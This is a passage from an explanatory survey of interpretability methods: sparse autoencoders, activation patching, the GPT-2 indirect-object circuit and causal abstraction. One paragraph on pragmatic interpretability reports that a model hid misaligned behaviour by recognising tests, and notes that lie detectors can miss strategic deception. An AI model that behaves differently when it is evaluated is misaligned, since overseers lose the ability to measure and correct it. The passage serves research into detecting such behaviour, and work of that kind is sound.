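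Lindsey and colleagues judged that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Failures are hard to interpret. When Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, the researchers found features for the rhyme word active before the line began in only about half the poems. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

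### Splitting up the weights instead

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, not the activations. Researchers look for components P₁, P₂, …, P_n that add up to the network's original weights W:

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n

Parameter decomposition methods split a network's weights into components, trained so that each is mathematically simple and the network needs only a few of them on any one input. For example, the network would need a component for recalling capitals on the Dallas prompt, but removing that component should not affect how it processes a recipe. This approach could identify parts of the network itself, whereas a transcoder learns a replacement that imitates them. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, the first author of the GPT-4 study, calls two versions, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, promising alternatives.

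The components add up to the real weights, so the full set leaves nothing out. Error can return when researchers explain the network's behavior on an input using only the few components that seem to matter, so they still have to check that the network behaves the same without the others. Researchers also choose what counts as simple, and a different choice could split the same weights into different components.

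### Do the features beat simpler tools?

Reconstruction error cannot show whether an SAE has found the concepts a network uses. A more practical test is whether its features help with a task that researchers could also do with simpler methods.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on probing. They collected 113 tasks with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a probe only on those features. They expected this to help most when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe limited to meaningful features would have fewer accidental patterns to fit.

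To keep the comparison fair, they imitated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then measures it on fresh examples. They asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Average performance did not improve with scarce or unbalanced data either. For mislabelled data, they had to compare SAE probes directly with ordinary logistic regression, and SAE probes did no better. SAE probes often did worse when the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, such as text in another language.

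The readable features did make one of these failures easier to diagnose. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight features, and one seemed to respond to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the feature for mentions of living rooms raised the probe's AUROC on altered text by 0.024.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering, which means changing activations to make a model write about a chosen concept. The 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE features for two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

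| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning (training a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

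The SAE should have had an advantage in detection, because every concept was the label of one of its features. Its low score suggests that many labels were wrong or too shallow, and Wu and colleagues say that poor labels explain at least part of the result. Using labelled examples to choose a better feature fixed most of the detection problem but did not improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well may still be poor at controlling it.

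Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched each tag to features active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

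This makes poor labels a better explanation of the AxBench scores, but part of the gain came from selection, since the features that Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure picked steered better than random ones even under their old labels. The study therefore shows that an SAE contains some features that both detect and control a topic, but not that a typical feature does so or that an SAE will have one for whatever concept a researcher needs.

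### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now regrets how it measured progress. Researchers kept lowering the reconstruction error at a given sparsity without knowing what error would be low enough. They learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. They had predicted that probes built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things researchers didn't know to look for, such as features that track whether a model can recall facts about a person or place. For a concept that researchers can already name, the team recommends building a dataset instead of using an SAE.

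In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers pick a safety problem, find a measurable task on current models that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Their leading example comes from Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic subtracted a vector derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this vector.

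The case shows that a researcher can do a lot without an explanation, but that some uncertainty remains. The vector might have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the behaviour it seemed to uncover. Google DeepMind thinks this unlikely but agrees that researchers must check for it. It also warns that optimising for a proxy can defeat the purpose of the proxy. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

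Leo Gao objects that a fix that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. He compares it to repairing software by changing settings at random until the fault disappears. Because future systems may differ greatly from today's, he wants to know why a method works. As evidence of progress, he points to small models that his team trained from scratch with most of their connections removed. In these models, half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as one that took more than two dozen whole attention heads to explain in an ordinary model. He acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team built models that were easier to understand rather than explaining an existing one.

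One commenter on Gao's essay questions whether full understanding is possible, because answering even one question about a network with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that could overturn the answer. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than simpler methods do, the commenter sees little difference between that and the pragmatic approach. The commenter still likes most of the ambitious projects and expects them to carry over better to future systems, so the two camps disagree more about how to judge research than about which research to do.

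Google DeepMind wants reverse engineering to be judged by its performance on tasks, like any other method. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this standard filters out the wrong work, because studies of a model's internals require more resources than prompting and so survive only if they beat it on some metric, whether or not they produce any understanding. This objection is weaker when the task itself tests understanding. Google DeepMind allows such tasks, since its definition of a proxy task includes correctly predicting what an intervention will do.

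Jørgensen and Hansen's result favors SAEs but does little to weaken the pragmatic case, because prompting still steered better and needs no SAE. Leo Gao would judge an explanation more strictly. He would replace a network's activations with values simulated from the written descriptions of its features, then check that performance holds up. He reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised, so for now researchers on the ambitious side have to measure their progress with weaker tests.

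## Intervention: ablating and patching activations

Lindsey and colleagues had to change activations inside Haiku itself before they could rely on their graph of the Dallas prompt. If a component matters for a behaviour, changing its activation should change the behaviour. The meaning of the result depends on which value researchers put in, which prompts they compare and how they measure the output.

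### Ways to remove a component

The forms of ablation differ in what replaces the component's activation. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, which can disrupt later components that rely on the activation's average value, even when the ablated component carries no information about the prompt. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. If all of those prompts ask for a landmark's city, this removes the component's information about which city is the answer but keeps any signal that the answer is a city.

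Resample ablation replaces an activation with its value from another prompt, so it adds information as well as removing it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example in which the language model Pythia 2.8B has to choose an athlete's sport from three options. Mean-ablating the whole model gave an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample ablation gave 0%, because the other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

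### Copying activations between prompts

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention. The difference between the prompt being run and the one that supplies the activation determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates those that deal with the language. Neither experiment will find a component that only signals that the answer is a place, because its activation is the same in all three prompts.

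Researchers call the prompt that produces the behaviour "clean" and the altered one "corrupted", and they can patch activations in either direction. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, and if the behaviour disappears, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it.

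Noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose component C activates only when A and B both do. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted. If C instead needs only one of them, restoring either A or B works, but corrupting one has no effect because the other is enough. Noising therefore misses redundant components, and denoising misses components that only work together.

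A component can also be "sufficient" in this sense and still depend on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which one head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean activation alone brings back "Prize", but only because that activation already includes the information the head copied.

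To measure partial effects, researchers often use the logit difference (LD), which is the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. They then scale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

restoration = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 4 higher than the logit for "Rome" on the Eiffel prompt and 2 lower on the Colosseum prompt. If patching one head from the Eiffel run into the Colosseum run raises the difference from −2 to 1, the restoration is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applies the same formula to a model that outputs a number instead of a word.

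Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logits to probabilities because components add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But logit differences can also mislead. In the invented example, a patch that damaged the model enough to make the two cities' logits equal would raise the difference from −2 to 0 and score 0.33 without restoring any information about the Eiffel Tower. Looking at the two logits separately would reveal this.

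One early method of corrupting the prompt added random noise to the token vectors, but with slightly too little noise the model could still recover the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results could change with the metric and the corruption method, and recommended replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

### Following one path, or estimating thousands of patches

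Patching a head's output changes the input to everything after it, so the result does not show which later component used the change. Path patching isolates one connection, from a sender to a receiver. Researchers first record all activations on both prompts. They then rerun the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the other prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and save the resulting input to the receiver. Finally, they run the original prompt again, replace only the receiver's input with the saved value, and measure the output.

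Testing every component takes a great many runs. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 14-token prompt takes 2,016 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates how the logit difference would respond to a small change in each activation. If *a* is the original activation and *a*′ the one to patch in, then

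change in LD ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂LD/∂a

This is a first-order approximation, which extends the slope at *a* in a straight line. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied it to the connections between components and discarded the least important connections. On average across their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than the existing automated methods.

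The straight-line estimate can be badly wrong when the patch is large. If a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, a small change barely shifts it, so the estimate is near zero even if a full replacement would move the attention elsewhere. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two types of failure that cause attribution patching to miss important components. They corrected for both and devised a way to bound the probability that some misses remain. The estimates are best used to choose which components to actually patch.

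### How GPT-2 small picks out the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They built prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no single right answer.

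They worked backwards from the output. Path patching from each head to the logits showed that three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) strongly favoured the right name. These heads paid most attention to "Mary", which suggested that they copied whatever name they attended to. To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the head's top five output tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads Name Movers.

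Wang and colleagues next asked why the Name Movers attended to "Mary" and not "John". They used path patching into the Name Movers' queries to identify four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject), and disrupting all four shifted attention towards "John". To test whether these heads passed on the repeated name itself or its position in the sentence, they patched in activations from prompts where only one of the two was reversed. Reversing the position lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name lowered it only to 1.77, so both signals mattered, but position had the larger effect. They then traced back further to the heads that detect the repetition.

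| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---:|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the repetition by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
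| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly weak in normal runs; take over the copying if the Name Movers are removed |

The circuit contains 26 heads. To test it as a whole, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all the other heads, using averages computed over the comparison prompts. The circuit is faithful if its average logit difference is close to the full model's. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

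Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that push in opposite directions. A version without the Backup and Negative Name Movers, and with fewer of the heads that detect repetition, had a gap of only 0.1. The test for completeness is harder: for every set of heads K in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and from the full model should leave similar performance:

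|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

If the model has a spare mechanism that the circuit omits, removing some sets of heads will break the circuit but not the model. The 26 heads form about 67 million possible sets, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that a search algorithm built to maximize the gap between the model's and the circuit's logit differences. The 26-head circuit did well on the random sets and whole classes, while the smaller version did not. But the search found gaps of up to 3.09 for the 26-head circuit, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference, so that circuit is not complete.

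Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large

For example, with the other three S-Inhibition heads already removed, removing the fourth lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed the test, but removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its normal value.

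All these tests left the MLPs running. When Wang and colleagues removed every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the 26 heads could not do the task alone. The circuit is best understood as an account of how attention moves the names around. It did suggest that repeating Mary's name in an extra sentence, so that both names appeared twice, would cause errors. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead.

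### When other components compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Movers when they ablated all three Name Movers and the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Path patching had shown that the Name Movers were important, since it froze the other heads and kept them from compensating. Someone who had run only the ablation might have concluded that the Name Movers did little.

This compensation, known as self-repair, occurs in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often made up for part of the loss. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation was about 70%, so a component that normally adds 2 logits would appear to add only 0.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can't be the only cause. Wang and colleagues had suspected it, but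 McGrath and colleagues saw self-repair in models trained without it.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object circuit to the two Negative Name Movers, heads that normally counteract the copying of names. When the Name Movers stop copying, these heads suppress less, which offsets part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary training text, in models of several families and sizes. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so researchers can't correct for it by multiplying their results by a fixed factor. Part of the repair came from the rescaling step before the output, which doesn't require a backup component.

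### Patching that creates a new pathway

A concept may correspond to a single direction in a component's activations, so researchers sometimes patch only that direction. For a unit vector *v*, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

h_B′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a network with three hidden units to show how this can mislead. For an input x, the hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and the output is 0h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit, h₁, varies with the input but has zero weight in the output, and h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

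If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. The output changes because patching along this direction turns the difference in h₁ between the two runs into activity in h₂, a pathway that is dormant in every normal run. This makes it look as though the direction carries the input. Overwriting both units with their values from the run on 5, which are 5 and 0, would have left the output at 1.

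Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places, and measured how much patching it reduced the logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What they patched after or in layer 8 | One direction | The same direction, without the part that later components ignore | The whole activation |
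|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the later components in the middle column are the Name Movers. The residual stream direction had a similar effect in all three tests, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores was removed. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is good evidence that a patch can work without any learned mechanism.

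Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion" and see such results as facts about how networks represent information across many units. They note that removing the ignored part can also make a genuine direction fail the test. In the three-unit network, doing this to h₃ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, but only because the remaining vector has length less than 1. Rescaling it to unit length restores the output to 5, so h₃ passes. With rescaling, the misleading direction also passes, because the network has only one output. This toy example therefore cannot show whether the test is sound.

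Their other objection is that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, against 74.8% for the residual stream, and they take the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They also note that if the model was almost undecided before patching, halving the logit difference would barely change its probabilities. But GPT-2 small usually prefers the right name by about 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits, which is substantial for one component.

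Both groups locate the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the MLP normally carries much of it. They mainly disagree about what to call the effect of the patch. Researchers can guard against the problem by also patching the whole component and being suspicious if one direction inside it has a much larger effect than the whole.

### Scores that change with the ablation

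The 87% faithfulness score also depends on how Wang and colleagues measured it. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions instead, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position than at particular ones.

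The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can have a good average score and still behave quite differently from the model on many prompts.

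There may be no single true score among these, because the ablation partly defines the task. Mean ablation over the comparison prompts preserves the information that the next word should be a name, so it tests how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must also determine that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method, so comparing those studies' faithfulness scores directly would mean little.

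### What recent work recommends

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe the whole procedure, to ablate connections if the circuit is a set of connections, and to report the worst cases along with the average. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that several common interventions produce activations unlike those in normal runs. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) therefore measures how far each patched activation lies from the usual range. It flags a component as suspect if the activation is unusual and the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. The flag is a useful warning, but an unusual activation does not prove that the effect is spurious.

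*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring proof that a circuit stays faithful across a continuous range of replacement values, not only the values researchers sampled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new prompts. It also suggests patching unrelated activations as a control.

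Even a set of clean results from patching one head at a time can miss how heads interact. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a head A whose output feeds head B. Summarise the two outputs as numbers *a* and *b*, and suppose that *b* normally equals *ma* + *c*. Patching A keeps the pair on that line, because B recomputes. Patching B leaves *a* at its clean value, *a*₀. Take any formula that predicts the logit difference from *a* and *b*, and add the term

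λ(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

This term matters only when both heads change. It is zero in both kinds of experiment, so neither can show whether it belongs in the formula. In real models the line is not exact, so patching one site at a time gives some evidence about the interaction, but often very little. In 171 of 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that the interaction was over ten times larger, in mean square, when they patched both sites together than when they patched one at a time.

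Kadu and colleagues then tested one connection in the indirect-object circuit. They measured how much replacing a Name Mover's output changed the logit difference, first with an S-Inhibition head left alone and then with that head altered. The Name Mover's effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts met the criteria they had set in advance for all eight templates. The effect did carry over between the two settings for this pair of heads, but they still call the result exploratory because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

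## Testing a whole proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has a faithfulness score of 87%. That score depends on which heads they kept, not on the roles they assigned to them, so swapping the descriptions of the Name Movers and the S-Inhibition heads would not have changed it. They checked several of the roles in separate experiments. To test a complete account of a computation, researchers have to state what value each part computes and predict how the output will change when that value changes.

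A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a network when the two respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory and describes many other methods in its terms, including activation patching and sparse autoencoders.

### An adder with two hidden units

Take an invented network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, using two hidden units:

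h₁ = 0.6(a + b) + 0.8c

h₂ = 0.8(a + b) − 0.6c

output = 1.4h₁ + 0.2h₂

The output always equals a + b + c. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b and then adds c. Written as a causal model, it has one intermediate variable, S, and two rules:

S = a + b

Y = S + c

A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes b + c and then adds a. Both algorithms give the right total for every input, so we cannot tell them apart from ordinary outputs.

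The hypothesis also needs an alignment, which specifies which activation carries S. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when a network and an algorithm agree under matching interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive causal abstraction, therefore assigns each variable a separate set of units.

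An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 1). In the algorithm, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source. Running the algorithm on the base with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. Running the rival algorithm on the base with b + c set to its source value, 6, gives 1 + 6 = 7. The source (4, 5, 6) would not have distinguished the two algorithms, because both would have predicted 12.

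In the simplest alignment, h₁ carries S. The hidden units are (4.2, 0.6) on the base and (6.2, 6.6) on the source. Copying h₁ from the source into the base run gives 1.4 × 6.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 8.8. The algorithm predicted 12, so this alignment fails.

The failure does not refute the algorithm, because a + b might lie along a direction that combines both units. Define two new coordinates:

s = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

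t = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

Substituting the formulas for h₁ and h₂ shows that s = a + b and t = c. On the base, s and t are both 3. Replacing s with the source's value of 9 and converting back gives hidden units of (7.8, 5.4), and the output is 1.4 × 7.8 + 0.2 × 5.4 = 12, as predicted.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Here are four of them, with outputs rounded to the nearest whole number when scoring:

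| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | After swapping h₁ | After swapping s |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 1) | 12 | 8.8 | 12 |
| (4, 5, 1) | (1, 2, 3) | 4 | 7.2 | 4 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (1, 3, 3) | 7 | 6.84 | 7 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The IIA is 4/4 = 100% for s and 2/4 = 50% for h₁. The two successes for h₁ come from pairs in which the base and source barely differ, so almost any swap would have passed. The 50% therefore does not mean that h₁ half-represents a + b. Adding more such pairs would raise the score without improving the alignment.

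### Learning the alignment

Nobody could guess the numbers 0.6 and 0.8 in a residual stream with thousands of entries. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns them. Researchers choose a layer and decide how many coordinates the variable should occupy. They then train an orthogonal matrix R, which turns the axes of activation space without stretching them. For each pair of inputs, they

1. run both inputs and multiply the two activation vectors by R,
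2. copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base,
3. undo the rotation and let the rest of the network run, and
4. adjust R to make the algorithm's predicted output more likely.

The loss is

L = −Σ log p(y* | base, swapped coordinates)

where y* is the output that the algorithm gives under the matching intervention. The network's own weights stay fixed. On the adder, which outputs a number, squared error could take the place of this loss. If R started by selecting h₁, training would turn the direction until the first swap in the table gave 12 instead of 8.8.

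*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case where the rotation was essential. A small network received two pairs of objects and judged whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects were identical in both pairs or different in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. An earlier study found no sets of neurons that carried those two results, but after a rotation it found directions that did.

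DAS is a supervised method that researchers train to produce the same outputs that count as success, so a high IIA has to hold on pairs of inputs they kept out of training.

### Causal scrubbing

In an interchange intervention, researchers change a value and predict the new output. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead tests replacements that should not matter if the hypothesis is correct. Researchers make all of these replacements at once and measure how much of the network's performance remains.

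To scrub the adder on (1, 2, 3), a researcher works backwards from the output. Under the hypothesis, s matters only because it represents a + b, so its value can come from any input whose first two numbers sum to 3, such as (0, 3, 8). Likewise, t matters only because it represents c, so its value can come from any input ending in 3, such as (7, 1, 3). Any activation not included in the hypothesis can come from any input at all. The output is still 6 after these replacements. If the hypothesis had placed a + b in h₁ and c in h₂, the same two inputs would have given h₁ = 8.2 and h₂ = 4.6, and the output would have been 12.4.

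Researchers repeat this with many random replacements and compare the average loss with two reference points:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_full)

L_full is the loss of the unmodified network, and L_random is its loss when its outputs come from unrelated inputs. A score of 1 means that scrubbing did not raise the loss.

Scrubbing is stricter than an interchange test about what a hypothesis leaves out. Suppose the adder sent half of c through a third unit that was left out of the hypothesis. Swapping s would leave this unit at its correct value for the base, so IIA would still be 100%. Scrubbing would give the unit a value from a random input, so the totals would be wrong.

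Interchange interventions are a stricter test of what the listed parts do. Scrubbing swaps s only between inputs with the same a + b, so it cannot detect a listed activation that has no effect on the output. It also doesn't penalise excessive detail. A claim that every activation depends on every part of the input would score 1 without explaining anything, because no other input would qualify as a replacement and scrubbing would change nothing.

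Both tests would pass the false claim that s carries a and b separately. The adder keeps only their sum, but neither test would produce a wrong answer because the output depends only on that sum. IIA compares only the outputs, whereas the formal definition of causal abstraction requires a function from the activation to the variable's value. The definition therefore excludes the claim, since s = 3 is not enough to recover 1 and 2.

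### Checking the intermediate values

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (ICML 2025), Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues test the intermediate values directly. They borrow from program analysis, where engineers prove facts about software by tracking a simplified version of its state. A researcher supplies one translation from activations to the algorithm's values and another in the reverse direction.

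Their central axioms set two requirements. The first, equivalence, is that translating the network's activations should give the values that the algorithm computes. For the adder on (1, 2, 3), the hidden layer should translate to S = 3 and c = 3. The second, replaceability, is that translating the algorithm's values back into activations and running the rest of the network should leave the output unchanged. In the adder, the values translate back to (4.2, 0.6), and the output should still be 6. Both requirements apply to each step separately and to all the steps up to a given point, because small errors in single steps can add up. The axioms allow a stated rate of error.

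The equivalence test would reject the claim that s carries a and b separately. But these checks keep all values consistent with a single input, so they give less direct evidence than an interchange intervention does about the effect of changing S alone. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a published account of a network that does modular addition and to a transformer they trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem.

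### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS searches only over rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map that can be undone. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this much freedom makes the test uninformative, because for any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions, some alignment map makes the two agree perfectly under every interchange intervention.

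The conditions are fairly mild:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- From every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The map in the proof behaves much like a lookup table. Since no two inputs share an activation vector, the map can handle each input separately. An interchange creates a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, and the map can convert that combination into an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The agreement then comes from the map and is no evidence of how the network computes.

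The two-unit adder has identical hidden values for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3). The rival hypothesis, which starts with b + c, predicts totals of 7 and 8 for these two bases when the source is (4, 5, 1). Identical hidden values cannot lead to both totals, so no map can make the rival fit. Rival hypotheses probably can't be ruled out this way in large language models. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input different activations.

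The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also experimented on networks that don't. Using reversible neural networks as alignment maps, they tested Pythia language models on a version of the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. IIA reached 100% for models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map gave near-perfect IIA from the start. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only once the model had finished training.

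The result was similar for the task of comparing pairs. With a complex enough map, a small network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80%. In the trained network, the results of the comparisons seemed to become harder to find in the third layer when the maps were rotations. This difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps, so a researcher who used only those would have missed the evidence about where the comparison took place.

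### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps, and Sutter and colleagues' own data give this some support. They trained small networks to follow one of two logically equivalent formulas, then tested both formulas on each network. At the trained layer, rotations gave near-perfect IIA for the formula the network had learned, but only about 75% or 65% for the other. Non-linear maps gave near-perfect IIA for both.

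Restricting the map to rotations works if the network represents the relevant variables as directions. Researchers often don't know whether it does, and a network may represent some variables in a more complicated way. A low IIA under rotations could therefore mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the map is too simple. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map that fits badly and a complex one that fits well. Researchers studying probes faced the same problem when a powerful classifier could learn the task by itself.

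Linear maps can also mislead. Consider a second adder, which computes the total directly and never uses its first hidden unit:

h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a + b + c

output = h₂

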